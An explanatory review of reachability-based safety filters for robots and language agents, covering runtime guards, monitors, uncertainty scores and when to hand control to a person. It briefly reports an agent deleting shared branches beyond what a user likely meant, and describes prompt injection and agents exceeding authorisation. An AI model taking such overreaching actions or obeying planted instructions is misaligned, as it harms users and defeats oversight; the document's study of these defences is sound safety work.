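Nobody can write down usable equations for sweets sliding out of an open bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, avoid the need for them with a **latent safety filter**, built in three stages:

1. They train a world model on recordings of the robot. An encoder turns each set of camera images into a latent state, which is a vector of numbers, and a second network predicts the next latent state for any action.
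2. They label the images that show a failure and train a classifier to recognise failures from the latent state. Its output serves as the margin *l*.
3. They learn V by reinforcement learning (trial and error), using the discounted version of the usual recursion. The trials all happen inside the world model, so the robot spills nothing while learning.

When the robot is running, the filter replaces any action whose predicted V is too low with the safest one it has learned.

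On a simulated car problem with a known exact solution, the filter classified 97.6% of states correctly from images and the car's heading, compared with 98.0% for a network that learned V from the true state and dynamics.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. The arm was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a minimum distance could not define failure. In one failed run, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but V had already turned negative at step 14, as they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter cut the toppling rate from 36% to 20%, and the robot completed the task in all the other runs. A rival method that learned the risk of failure reduced the rate to 22%, but left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

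Nakamura and colleagues then had a real robot arm lift an open bag of Skittles. A deliberately poor policy, which lifted the bag by its closed end, spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 runs, and in 3 of those it lost a single sweet. The filter also overrode a person steering the arm remotely when they pulled the bag up sharply, but it let the same person lift the bag by its open end.

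### Imagined escapes

The filter worked with Skittles bags in new colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the bags as similar, but the prediction network had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. They say the robot can be guaranteed to avoid failure only "in its representation of the world".

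Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give a starker example in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They trained a world model on recordings in which a car never entered one of two forbidden regions. When the car was simulated driving into that region, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place elsewhere. V was therefore high where it should have been negative. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it searches for the actions with the highest V, so it tends to find the model errors that raise V the most.

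### Counting the unknown as failure

The repair by Seo and colleagues changes the margin:

new margin = min{ *l*(*z*), κ × (ε − *u*) }

Here *z* is the latent state, *u* is the uncertainty of the prediction that led to it, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. Suppose the classifier gives a safe margin of 0.8, but *u* is 0.7, ε is 0.5 and κ is 1. The new margin is then −0.2, so the state counts as a failure.

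The recursion then carries this backwards in time, so V is negative wherever the robot can no longer avoid ending up in unfamiliar territory. Unlike an ordinary novelty detector, the method therefore identifies these states in advance, and its fallback learns to steer away from unfamiliar territory.

To estimate *u*, Seo and colleagues train five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state. Each gives a probability distribution, whose spread they measure by its entropy *H*:

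*u* = *H*(all predictions pooled) − average *H*(each prediction)

Like Lee and Har's variance formula, this score separates uncertainty due to a lack of data from randomness, which the subtraction removes. The score *u* is zero if all the predictions are the same, and log 5, or about 1.6, for five equally precise predictions that do not overlap. It depends on the action as well as the state, because an imagined escape ends in a latent state that looks familiar.

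Conformal calibration sets the threshold ε from held-out recordings. In most of the tests, a new run of the familiar kind has at least a 95% chance of staying below ε in 95% of its steps. Like any threshold set from familiar runs, ε limits only false alarms. Its exact value matters. In one car simulation, raising ε by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states that the filter classified as safe from 5% to 56%. Lowering ε by 0.3 did much less harm, reducing the share of safe states that the filter recognised from 93% to 85%.

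In the main simulated test, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Over 1,000 starting positions, the results were:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and *u* | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and plain ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

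The score in the last row does not distinguish lack of data from randomness, and the robot often made no progress when using it. The recommended version also intervened often, overriding more than a third of all actions.

The difference was larger on a real robot arm playing Jenga. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down. The tower still fell in 82% of replays when the filter used only labelled failures, and in 8% when the filter also used uncertainty.

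Uncertainty helps most when recordings of failure are scarce. With 1,000 careful car runs and no random ones, the filter without uncertainty told safe states from unsafe ones with 50% accuracy (averaged over the two kinds), no better than guessing, while the filter with uncertainty scored 84%. Adding 500 random runs, some of which ended in failure, raised both scores to 97%.

### What the combined value means

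A positive V means that, according to the world model, some course of action avoids every failure the classifier can detect and every prediction the ensemble marks as highly uncertain. A negative V means that the filter has found no such course, which may be because failure is unavoidable or only because the robot is in an unfamiliar situation.

A positive V is therefore reassuring only if the ensemble disagrees whenever the model is wrong, and often it doesn't. In four simulated control tasks, *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the type of world model that Seo and colleagues used. Long predictions that started in unfamiliar states tended to drift back towards familiar ones. The ensemble's disagreement then fell, although the predicted movement was still far from the real one. Disagreement was a good guide to the error of a single step, but not to errors that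 build up over many steps.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar limit. Disagreement tracked prediction error fairly well while the robot followed its usual policy (a correlation of 0.678), but hardly at all under random actions (0.027). Estimates of uncertainty can also be ranked correctly but be badly wrong in size. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), an ensemble predicted a robot's movement 100 steps ahead. Its ranges should have contained the true value 68% of the time but did so only 15% of the time, even though the networks had been trained independently.

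The encoder can also discard the information needed to tell safe states from unsafe ones. If a safe state and an unsafe one produce the same latent state, no classifier that uses only that latent state can distinguish them. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this problem by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells and counting the safe examples that share a cell with a dangerous one. If 300 of 1,000 safe examples do, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 30% of safe actions to block every recorded dangerous one. A conformal threshold can limit how many dangerous actions such a filter accepts, but it does so by refusing safe ones too. In the paper's navigation test, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels refused the fewest safe actions of three designs and let the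 robot reach the most goals.

### Learning from wrong predictions

A robot can also detect that its model is wrong by comparing its predictions with what happens. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this on a simulated car that enters a slippery zone and suddenly moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement barely changed, and the car crashed when it used Seo and colleagues' filter.

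Cao and Bansal instead measure prediction error as the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder computes from the next image. Recent errors set a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest V within that radius. The radius shrinks when predictions are accurate, so the filter interferes less. In the slippery zone, the radius grew and the filter steered the car away in time.

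They also ran 480 tests on a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived two-thirds of a second late, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best rival filter. In a separate simulation with altered conditions, the filter by Seo and colleagues had the fewest failures, but it flagged so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

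The formal guarantee is weak. With the settings used in the hardware tests, it gives a 75% chance that the prediction error stays within the radius for at least 38% of the steps in a 100-step run. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and the filter's own interventions can break that assumption. More fundamentally, the method can react only after a wrong prediction, so it suits a lasting fault, such as a delayed camera, better than a sudden one that causes a failure at the first mistake.

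*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) also restores the worst-case disturbance, which earlier latent filters had lost. Those filters evaluated safety under the model's ordinary predictions, so an egg that usually slides off a spatula looked safe even if a little extra oil would flip it. The new version evaluates safety under the worst next state in a calibrated set of plausible ones. The set has to exclude unfamiliar latent states, because otherwise it could include impossible disasters and the robot would not move. On a real arm, this reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

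Seo's 2025 filter treats an unfamiliar prediction as a danger, while the 2026 filter rejects it as unrealistic. Both approaches are reasonable, since the first concerns where the robot might go and the second concerns what the disturbance might do. But an engineer who combined them carelessly could exclude a real hazard because nobody had recorded it.

### Failure conditions in words

All these filters use a fixed definition of failure. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, train one that also takes a written instruction as input, such as "avoid the milk box", so the same scene can have a different V for different users.

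The filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76% to 46% when the robot moved a block, and from 84% to 72% when it wiped a table. But success at moving the block also fell from 100% to 40%, and the share of dirt wiped fell from 62% to 6%. The filter did respond to the words, since in the block task the arm touched objects it was free to touch in 74% of attempts and forbidden ones in 26%. With objects that were new to the filter, the figures were 60% and 52%, so most of this difference disappeared.

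Someone still has to define failure during training. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models as judges, and the most accurate model overall recognised only 56% of failures. They therefore used a hand-written distance rule, which works for "avoid the bottle" but not for "don't leave the cup somewhere unstable".

### Humanoids that practise near-falls

In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) learn a value that indicates whether a walking robot's balancing controller could still save it. They use a Unitree G1 humanoid and describe its state with 69 variables. In the sign convention used here, a high value means that the controller will probably bring the robot to a stable stand within three seconds. They average the value over random variations because no humanoid could withstand a worst case that combined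 every disturbance.

Normal practice runs contain few near-falls, and placing a simulated robot in a random pose can push its foot through the floor. Feng and colleagues therefore use uncertainty to choose which states to train on next. They train a second controller to nudge the walking robot into states where the value is uncertain, while avoiding those from which it would clearly fall. The balancing controller then tries to recover from each new state, and the results go into the training data. After unfamiliar pushes, the monitor correctly classified 67% of recoverable states at first and 89% after 30 rounds of training. States that are still unfamiliar at the end are treated as unrecoverable.

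In simulation, the monitor raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking. Under the strongest pushes, it reduced falls from 12.2% to 8.9% of runs. When sensor faults impaired the walking controller and there were no pushes, it reduced falls from 35.0% to 10.6% but fired in 93% of runs. About nine in ten of the runs that would have stayed upright must therefore have contained an alarm, which is a good trade-off for an automatic balancing controller.

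### When the fallback is a person

A person could not work with alarms at that rate. The calibration by Seo and colleagues also allows a share of the steps in a familiar run to be flagged. That share was 10% for the Jenga robot, so a one-minute run at 15 steps per second could contain 90 flagged steps and still meet the guarantee. An automatic controller corrects each one and continues. If the trigger calls a person, the engineer should instead calibrate on the highest score in each run.

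The safe set also changes when the fallback is a person. Mootz and colleagues, like Feng and colleagues, define a recoverable state by what a particular fallback can do from there. A person takes several seconds to respond and does so imperfectly, and the training labels have to include both the delay and the imperfect response. At 15 steps per second, a 3-second delay means predicting 45 steps ahead, which is about where Berger and colleagues found that disagreement stops reflecting the error. On the humanoid, under the strongest pushes, an average of 0.58 seconds passed between a confident prediction of a fall and the torso hitting the ground, far too little time for a person to respond.

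The takeover request should depend on why V is negative. One way to find out is to learn two values, one from known failures alone and one from both known failures and uncertainty. If both values are exact, the second is never higher than the first.

| V from known failures | V with uncertainty | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Carry on |
| Positive | Negative | Slow down or hold still if that is safe, show the person what is unfamiliar, and ask whether to continue |
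| Negative | Negative | Take the safest known action at once, and tell the person which failure is coming and how long is left |

In the middle row, the person contributes knowledge. For example, they may recognize the strange object as confetti and tell the robot to carry on. Recording what happens next can also make the situation familiar the next time it occurs. In the bottom row, the person contributes a better action, if they have one and there is time to use it. Asking them to inspect the scene would waste the remaining seconds. If the present prediction is very uncertain, the first value is also unreliable, and the robot should tell the person that it cannot determine whether it is in danger.

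Seo and colleagues include a simple version of a combined trigger. If the task policy's action looks unsafe, the fallback policy takes over. If the fallback's action would also lead somewhere unfamiliar, the robot should "halt and request human intervention". In their Jenga demonstration, the robot carried on when a block changed colour and halted when the images differed drastically from its training data.

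Once the person has control, the filter should stop treating unfamiliarity as failure. A good rescue may involve movements the robot has never seen, and the Jenga filter was built to override such movements even when a person made them.

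## Can reachability analysis be extended to language agents?

A language agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions such as tool calls, purchases or driving commands. Engineers can apply reachability analysis to such agents, but the result is usually an estimated probability of failure rather than a proof. Existing proofs cover the tools and machines around the model.

### Matching the parts

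Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, match most parts of a reachability problem to parts of a language agent. The table follows their mapping and adds a row for the disturbance:

| Part | Car | Language agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | Balances, files, permissions and anything else the agent can change |
| Action | Acceleration | A tool call or a message |
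| Dynamics | Laws of motion | How software, websites and people respond |
| Disturbance | Wind or a slope | Inputs nobody on the agent's side controls, such as a stranger's email |
| Failure set | A collision | An overdrawn account or a deleted database |

They define failure by what happens in the world, regardless of how the model words its output. In one test, an agent has to bring a shopping cart's total down to a budget of $50 and can remove at most five items before checkout. V is the budget minus the lowest total the agent can still reach.

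Suppose ten items cost $120 in total and the five most expensive cost $80 together. Removing those five leaves $40, so V is +$10. If the agent instead starts by removing a $2 item, it can remove only four more, so it must keep at least one of the five most expensive items, the cheapest of which costs $14. The lowest total it can reach is now $52, so V is −$2.

That first removal made the cart cheaper, so a check that considers one step at a time would approve it, even though it made failure certain. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) raises this objection to many existing guardrails, the programs that check a model's output and block what they judge unsafe. The paper explains that a guardrail without look-ahead may detect an unsafe outcome only after the agent is committed to it.

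Few agents have a state as simple as a shopping cart. The transcript of everything the model has read and written is a complete record, but it grows with every step, so past runs hardly ever contain the same state. A short list of facts, such as whether the agent can write to a folder, does recur across runs but may leave out something important. The disturbance is even harder to specify, because an engineer can measure how strong the wind gets, but there is no comparable limit on what a web page or an email can contain.

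### When damage is always within reach

Without such limits, a worst-case calculation has to allow for every action the tools accept, including every possible payment if the agent has a payment tool. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even a very unlikely tool call remains possible. An attacker can also make such a call likely by hiding instructions in a page the agent reads, which is called prompt injection.

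A chain of four states shows how this affects a trigger. The agent starts with ordinary work and sometimes enters a risky state, such as having permission to delete files. The probabilities of the next state are:

| Present state | Finished | Ordinary work | Risky state | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Risky state | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

Damage is reachable from both states, so a worst-case trigger fires as soon as the task begins. If the agent can always stop safely, it can avoid damage from any state where damage has not already occurred, so a trigger that tests only the best-effort value of the present state fires too late.

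The probability of damage is more informative. If *p* is the probability that a run eventually ends in damage, then:

*p*(work) = 0.1 × *p*(risky)

*p*(risky) = 0.1 + 0.2 × *p*(work)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives *p*(risky) = 0.1/0.98, or 0.102, and *p*(work) is a tenth of that, 0.010. A trigger that fires when the chance of staying safe is below 95% therefore fires in the risky state, where the chance is 89.8%, but not during ordinary work, where it is 99.0%.

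This resembles the recursion for the policy-conditioned value Vπ, but it averages over the possible next states instead of taking the worst one. The trigger calls a person in 10% of tasks, and about nine in ten of those calls are false alarms. Without the trigger, roughly one task in 98 ends in damage.

### Estimating the probabilities from past runs

Real agents do not come with a table of probabilities, so *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) estimates them from recordings. An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no questions, called predicates. For a household robot that cooks, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state.

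The program counts how often one state follows another in past runs. This gives a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. While the agent works, the program looks up the agent's chance of staying safe and intervenes if that chance is below a threshold θ.

A transition missing from the recordings may still be possible, so the program adds one imaginary observation of every transition that the expert hasn't ruled out. If the risky state in the example had occurred 30 times without damage, the estimated probability of damage at the next step would be 1/33, or 3%, instead of zero.

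The method's sampling bound gives the number of runs needed for a chosen accuracy. The driving tests would have needed between 185 and 1,016 runs for 95% confidence that the estimated chance of staying safe is within 10 percentage points of the true one. The household tests would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 for a stronger version of the guarantee. Wang, Wei and colleagues used 30 runs per scenario or task, so the guarantee does not apply to their results. Even an accuracy of 10 points would be too coarse for the four-state example, where the two chances differ by 9 points.

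The driving tests used Apollo, an automated-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. The trigger fired before the violation in all seven unsafe scenarios:

| Threshold θ | Warning before the violation | Safe drives flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 s | 100% |

At the threshold that produced no false alarms, the longest warning came 15.84 seconds before a car broke a rule about yellow lights. Three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation, including one of the two that preceded a collision. These times are measured up to the violation, so the lead times were shorter.

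At θ = 0.7, the program flagged every safe drive because at some point in each one it estimated the chance of staying safe at below 70%. A 95% threshold works well in the four-state example, but it would have been useless here, since it would also have flagged every safe drive.

The household tests did use a language agent, with GPT-4o mini choosing a simulated robot's actions. With θ at 0.9, the results depended heavily on what happened after the trigger fired:

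| Response | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the model and let it choose again | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Halt | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Warning the model reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of the completed tasks. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent then finished only about one task in ten.

The halting figures are the better guide to human takeover, because every halt would require calling a person. If the tasks were equally hard under both conditions, the trigger stopped about four in five of the runs that would have ended well.

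### Learning the value from text

Pandya and colleagues estimate V itself. Their system, ReGuard, is a small language model trained to read a description of the situation and score each action the agent might take. If the agent's proposed action scores zero or less, ReGuard replaces it with the action that has the highest score. The training rule is the discounted recursion that other researchers have used with camera images:

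Q(*z*, *a*) = (1 − γ) × *l*(*s*′) + γ × min{ *l*(*s*′), max over *a*′ of Q(*z*′, *a*′) }

Here *z* is the model's internal representation of the text so far, *s*′ is the true next state and γ is 0.99. Only the simulator knows *s*′, and it uses this to calculate the margin *l* during training. Afterwards ReGuard works from text alone. (The driving version of the rule also includes reaching a goal.)

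In the main test, a simulated car travels at constant speed past two round obstacles. At each step, ReGuard reads a text description of the car's position, heading and distances, then chooses to turn left, turn right or go straight. The car reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs with ReGuard, compared with 85.2% with a small network that learned from the true state.

ReGuard was less reliable as a trigger. It correctly identified 99% of the actions after which its own recovery policy could keep the car safe, but only 56% of the actions that led to failure, so a trigger based on its score would miss the other 44%. Pandya and colleagues explain that ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover.

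The world behind the text is also very simple. It has three state variables, two for position and one for heading, which is few enough to calculate V exactly on a grid. ReGuard took 66 hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with one hour for the network that used the true state. The world of an agent that handles a company's email can't be described with so few variables, so nobody could check the agent's learned V against an exact answer.

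The shopping test had only eight starting carts. ReGuard brought seven of them under budget, and so did GPT-4o without special training. The small model ReGuard was built on brought five under budget. The difference between five and seven is too small to support much of a conclusion.

ReGuard's clearest benefit was its timing. Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor to recognise actions that would cause a crash at the next step. Pairing this monitor with a separate recovery policy hardly improved the success rate, because the monitor often fired when the car could no longer avoid the obstacle. ReGuard learned its trigger and recovery policy together, so it tended to fire early enough for that policy to work.

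Training requires a simulator that reliably reports consequences such as a crash or an overspent budget, and many kinds of agents have no such simulator. ReGuard also falls back on its own recovery policy, which acts immediately, so its V does not apply to a handover to a person, who may take time to respond.

Pandya and colleagues did test a version that gives advice to a driver, but another language model played the driver. In one setting, the advice raised the success rate from 45% to 64%, with ReGuard intervening at 62% of the steps. A human driver would find that exhausting. (ReGuard also received the correct steering choice in its instructions, so the test mainly measured how well it could persuade the driver.)

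### Reachability inside the model

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies the reachability calculation to a language model's hidden states, the vectors it computes while writing. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The paper treats the vector for the latest token as the state and the model's process for producing the next token as the dynamics.

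The failure set contains any text that a classifier rates as more likely offensive than not. V is the lowest margin the text will have if the model continues, so it is a policy-conditioned value. Karnik and Bansal write that when V is zero or less, the model is "guaranteed to produce a harmful completion".

For the exact V this is true by definition, because V describes the text that the model is about to write. Using it as a guarantee about a real system requires four further conditions:

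- The model always chooses its most likely next token. In ordinary use, models often choose partly at random, so the same beginning can have a harmless or a harmful ending.
- The vector contains everything that affects the rest of the text. The model also uses stored data about all the earlier tokens, which Karnik and Bansal leave out because it keeps growing.
- The classifier recognises harm. It learned to detect offensive language from about 58 million tweets, so it could easily overlook a polite message that sends money to a thief.
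- The program knows the exact V. In practice, a neural network estimates it.

The measured error rates are far from a guarantee. For Llama 2 7B, the more cautious version of the method flagged 98% of offensive completions, but also 25% of those that were not offensive. In one test collection, 14% of the model's completions were offensive. At those rates, only about 39% of flagged completions would be offensive.

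This version gave warnings 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average. A model can write that many tokens in a fraction of a second, which would be far too little time for a driver to react. A short warning is less of a problem with text, because a program can withhold the text for as long as a person needs to read it.

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) makes more cautious claims. It steers hidden states with control barrier functions, which limit how quickly a system may approach the edge of its safe set, and it states that its guarantees hold only if the learned boundary captures the intended safety property. The boundary is learned from examples in which every token of an unsafe response counts as unsafe, even the harmless opening words. The control barrier functions can keep the hidden state on one side of this boundary, but they cannot verify that the boundary is in the right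 place.

### Verifying the tools and the machine

A proof can leave out the language model if it covers everything through which the model acts. For a robot or a vehicle, engineers can apply reachability analysis to the physical system, whose equations they know. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) proposes this for robots that take commands from a language model.

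In *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) use a language model to translate a person's command into a formula with time limits. A Hamilton-Jacobi calculation then checks whether the vehicle can satisfy each part of the formula. If any part is impossible, the system rejects the mission, explains which part failed and asks the person to change the command.

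In one test, a virtual school bus had to visit three stops between 8:30 and 9:00, but a school zone closed until 9:00 blocked the way to one of them. GPT-4o answered that the mission was feasible, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 gave less definite answers. All three models had included the closure in their formulas, and the calculation correctly showed each time that the mission was infeasible. If a model had left the closure out, the calculation could have shown the mission to be feasible, because it checks only the formula it receives. It also checks the parts of the formula separately, so it can miss a conflict between two parts that are each possible alone.

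Engineers can write rules for a software agent's tools, even though the agent has no equations of motion. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks every tool call against a policy written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. For example, a policy may require that a customer owns an order and has confirmed the exact exchange requested. If evidence is missing, the program refuses the call. Sankar and colleagues prove that the program allows a call only when the policy does, whichever model proposed it.

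In customer-service tasks, five language models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something when they ran without the guard, and none when they ran with it. When the guard explained its refusals, task success was 70.9%, not significantly different from the 72.7% without it. Of the 1,702 calls the guard stopped, 338 were changes that the customer had not confirmed. Asking for that confirmation is a small handover, in which a person decides about one action and the agent then continues.

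LeanGuard does not look ahead, and many software agents don't need it to. If refusing a call always leaves the agent in a safe state, the safe set is every state outside the failure set, so checking the next call is enough. Checking only the next action is not enough for a robot that has left the stove on, because doing nothing is also dangerous.

The proof covers only the rules written in Lean. A language model judge still found breaches of the full written policy in 6.5% of the guarded tasks, compared with 9.7% of the unguarded ones. In a second set of tests, attackers tried to misuse agents that had permission only to read data. The guard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success at legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Since no forbidden call could run, the attacks that still succeeded must have done so without one.

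### A limit on risk for any model

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, combine probabilities with a worst case. Their states are combinations of predicates, as in ProbGuard, and their actions are types of tool call. One action halts the agent and hands control to a person. The highest probability of damage within *k* steps is:

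risk_k(*s*) = max over permitted *a*, max over plausible *p*, of the sum of *p*(*s*′) × risk_(k−1)(*s*′)

The first maximum assumes that the model always chooses the most dangerous action the filter permits. The second uses the most dangerous probabilities *p* compatible with the recorded data. If the resulting risk is above the limit, the program forbids more actions until the risk is low enough.

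The calculation describes how the tools respond to any action the model chooses, so engineers can replace the model without redoing the calculation. ProbGuard's chain includes the model's own behavior, so a new model may need new recordings.

The amount of data matters a great deal. The table applies Baheri and Wei's formula to the four-state example at 95% confidence, assuming that the recorded frequencies happen to equal the true probabilities:

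| Recorded visits to each of the two states | Limit on the probability of damage from ordinary work |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.4% |

The true probability is 1.0%. With 100 visits, a trigger that allows a 5% risk would fire as soon as work began, just like the worst-case trigger. Recording 1,000 visits to the risky state would take about 9,800 runs, and about 100 of them would end in damage. Engineers would have to collect this data in a sandbox, a test environment where damage does not matter.

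Baheri and Wei tested the filter with seven controllers, six of them built on language models, and saw no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 runs. They also tested it with a hazard that was missing from the recordings. The filter's limit still held, but a simpler method that relied on the recorded frequencies certified the system as safe and then failed.

The limit depends on stopping always being safe and on engineers listing every possible result of each tool call, though they don't need to know how likely each one is. The predicates must also capture everything in the agent's history that affects how the tools respond. Baheri and Wei can allow for small errors in this last assumption, but doing so raises the limit by an amount that grows with the length of the task. If the history can change the next-state probabilities by a total of 0.01, the limit for a 20-step task may rise by 10 percentage points.

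*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) similarly uses "certified" to refer to fixed predicates or to stated assumptions about probabilities, "not universal semantic safety". Someone still has to choose predicates that correspond to real harm.

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) identify this translation from ordinary language into formal rules as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated only 25 to 34% of descriptions correctly. Their review of 38 studies, whose main search ended in May 2026, found no system that gave a formal safety guarantee for a whole task.

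Dantas and colleagues also describe a study in which agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, even though 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues warn that this result comes from a single study, but it illustrates why a guard has to cover every route to a failure.

### The question, the recursion and the proof

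The central question of reachability analysis carries over well. For an agent as for a car, a useful trigger must consider whether failure is still avoidable, since a harmless-looking step can remove the last safe option. The recursion carries over too, although language-agent methods usually replace its worst case with an average or a learned estimate:

| Method | How it treats the language model | What the proof covers |
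|---|---|---|
| Wang, Wei and colleagues | Behaves as in past runs | The error of the estimate, given enough runs |
| Pandya and colleagues | A recovery policy can replace its actions | Nothing about the learned value |
| Karnik and Bansal | Always chooses its most likely token | Nothing about the learned value |
| Baheri and Wei | Chooses the worst permitted action | A limit on the probability of damage, given the predicates |
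| Sankar and colleagues | May propose any action | No call that breaks the written policy runs |

Reachability analysis can provide a proof for a language agent only where engineers can list the relevant states, the permitted actions and their possible results. For irreversible actions, a practical takeover trigger uses a proven rule, such as requiring a person's confirmation before the agent deletes a database. The system can also call a person earlier, when an estimated probability crosses a threshold tested on that agent's own runs.

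## Can a language agent's uncertainty tell it when to call a person?

A language agent's uncertainty can show when it should ask a question, but not which actions are too dangerous for it to take on its own. Uncertainty scores are attractive because, unlike ProbGuard and ReGuard, they need no list of states and no simulator. Most come directly from the agent's own model as it works.

### Scores from a language model

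A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, turn these probabilities into scores for an action, such as a tool call of *L* tokens:

sequence score = −(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*_L)

perplexity score = sequence score / *L*

The perplexity score is the logarithm of what is usually called perplexity, and it can disagree with the sequence score. Suppose a short command has four tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.6 and 0.99, and a long one has 40 tokens with a probability of 0.98 each. The long command has the higher sequence score (0.81 against 0.54) only because it is long, while the short one has the higher perplexity score (0.14 against 0.02) because of the token with a probability of 0.6. A third score, mean token entropy, also depends on how probability was spread over the tokens the model did not choose.

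A program can also sample several answers and measure how much they disagree. It first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" don't count as disagreement. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that actions are harder to group, because whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences. For example, two commands may both tidy a folder, but the files may be recoverable after only one of them.

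The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, which works even if the provider hides the token probabilities.

Finally, a small network called a probe can read the model's internal activity, as Gu and colleagues' detector does for robots. A probe's training labels determine what it measures. In *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) trained a probe to recognise when a model's reasoning has settled on an action. Stopping the reasoning at that point saves computation, but the model can settle on the wrong action.

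Piatrashyn and colleagues compared several scores on 2,411 steps from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Another model, GPT-5.2, had labelled each step right or wrong. The table gives the chance that a wrong step scored higher than a right one, which would be 50% for guessing:

| Score | Computed on the action | Computed on the reasoning before it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 71% | 60% |
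| Sequence score | 70% | 68% |
| Perplexity score | 68% | 62% |

Three scores based on disagreement between sampled actions reached only 55 to 58%.

A more basic problem is that uncertainty scores won't flag a harmful, irreversible action if the model is confident in it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a software project). The agent tried to delete the shared copies on the server, although the user may have meant only the local ones. If the model is confident that deleting the shared copies is the right next step, every token has a high probability and repeated samples agree.

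Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists four reasons an agent may take a dangerous action: it may exceed what the user authorised, misjudge the action's effects, follow instructions planted by an attacker, or pursue a goal of its own (which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice). The agent's uncertainty may reveal some of the misjudged effects. In the other cases, the agent may have no doubt about what to do.

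### When a question is worth its cost

Let *e* be the chance that the agent is wrong, *C* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of asking a person. Acting costs *e* × *C* on average, so the agent should ask when:

*e* × *C* > *c*, or *e* > *c*/*C*

If an error costs 20 times as much as asking a person, the agent should ask whenever its chance of error is above 5%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, provided the agent estimates its chance of error correctly. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by 10 percentage points won't ask until its true chance of error exceeds 15%.

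The rule assumes that the person always answers correctly. If the person catches only a share *r* of the agent's errors, asking is worthwhile when *e* × *r* × *C* > *c*. At *r* = 0.5, the 5% threshold rises to 10%.

The threshold also depends on the action. An error in a scratch file might be as bad as interrupting a person with two questions, which puts the threshold at 50%. If deleting a company's database by mistake is as bad as 100,000 questions, the threshold is 0.001%. Checking that a score is accurate at that level would take hundreds of thousands of recorded examples.

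Whether a person is the best source of help depends on why the agent is uncertain. Lin and colleagues recommend that the agent ask the user when an instruction has several possible meanings, look up a fact when one is missing, and repeat a query when a tool is unreliable.

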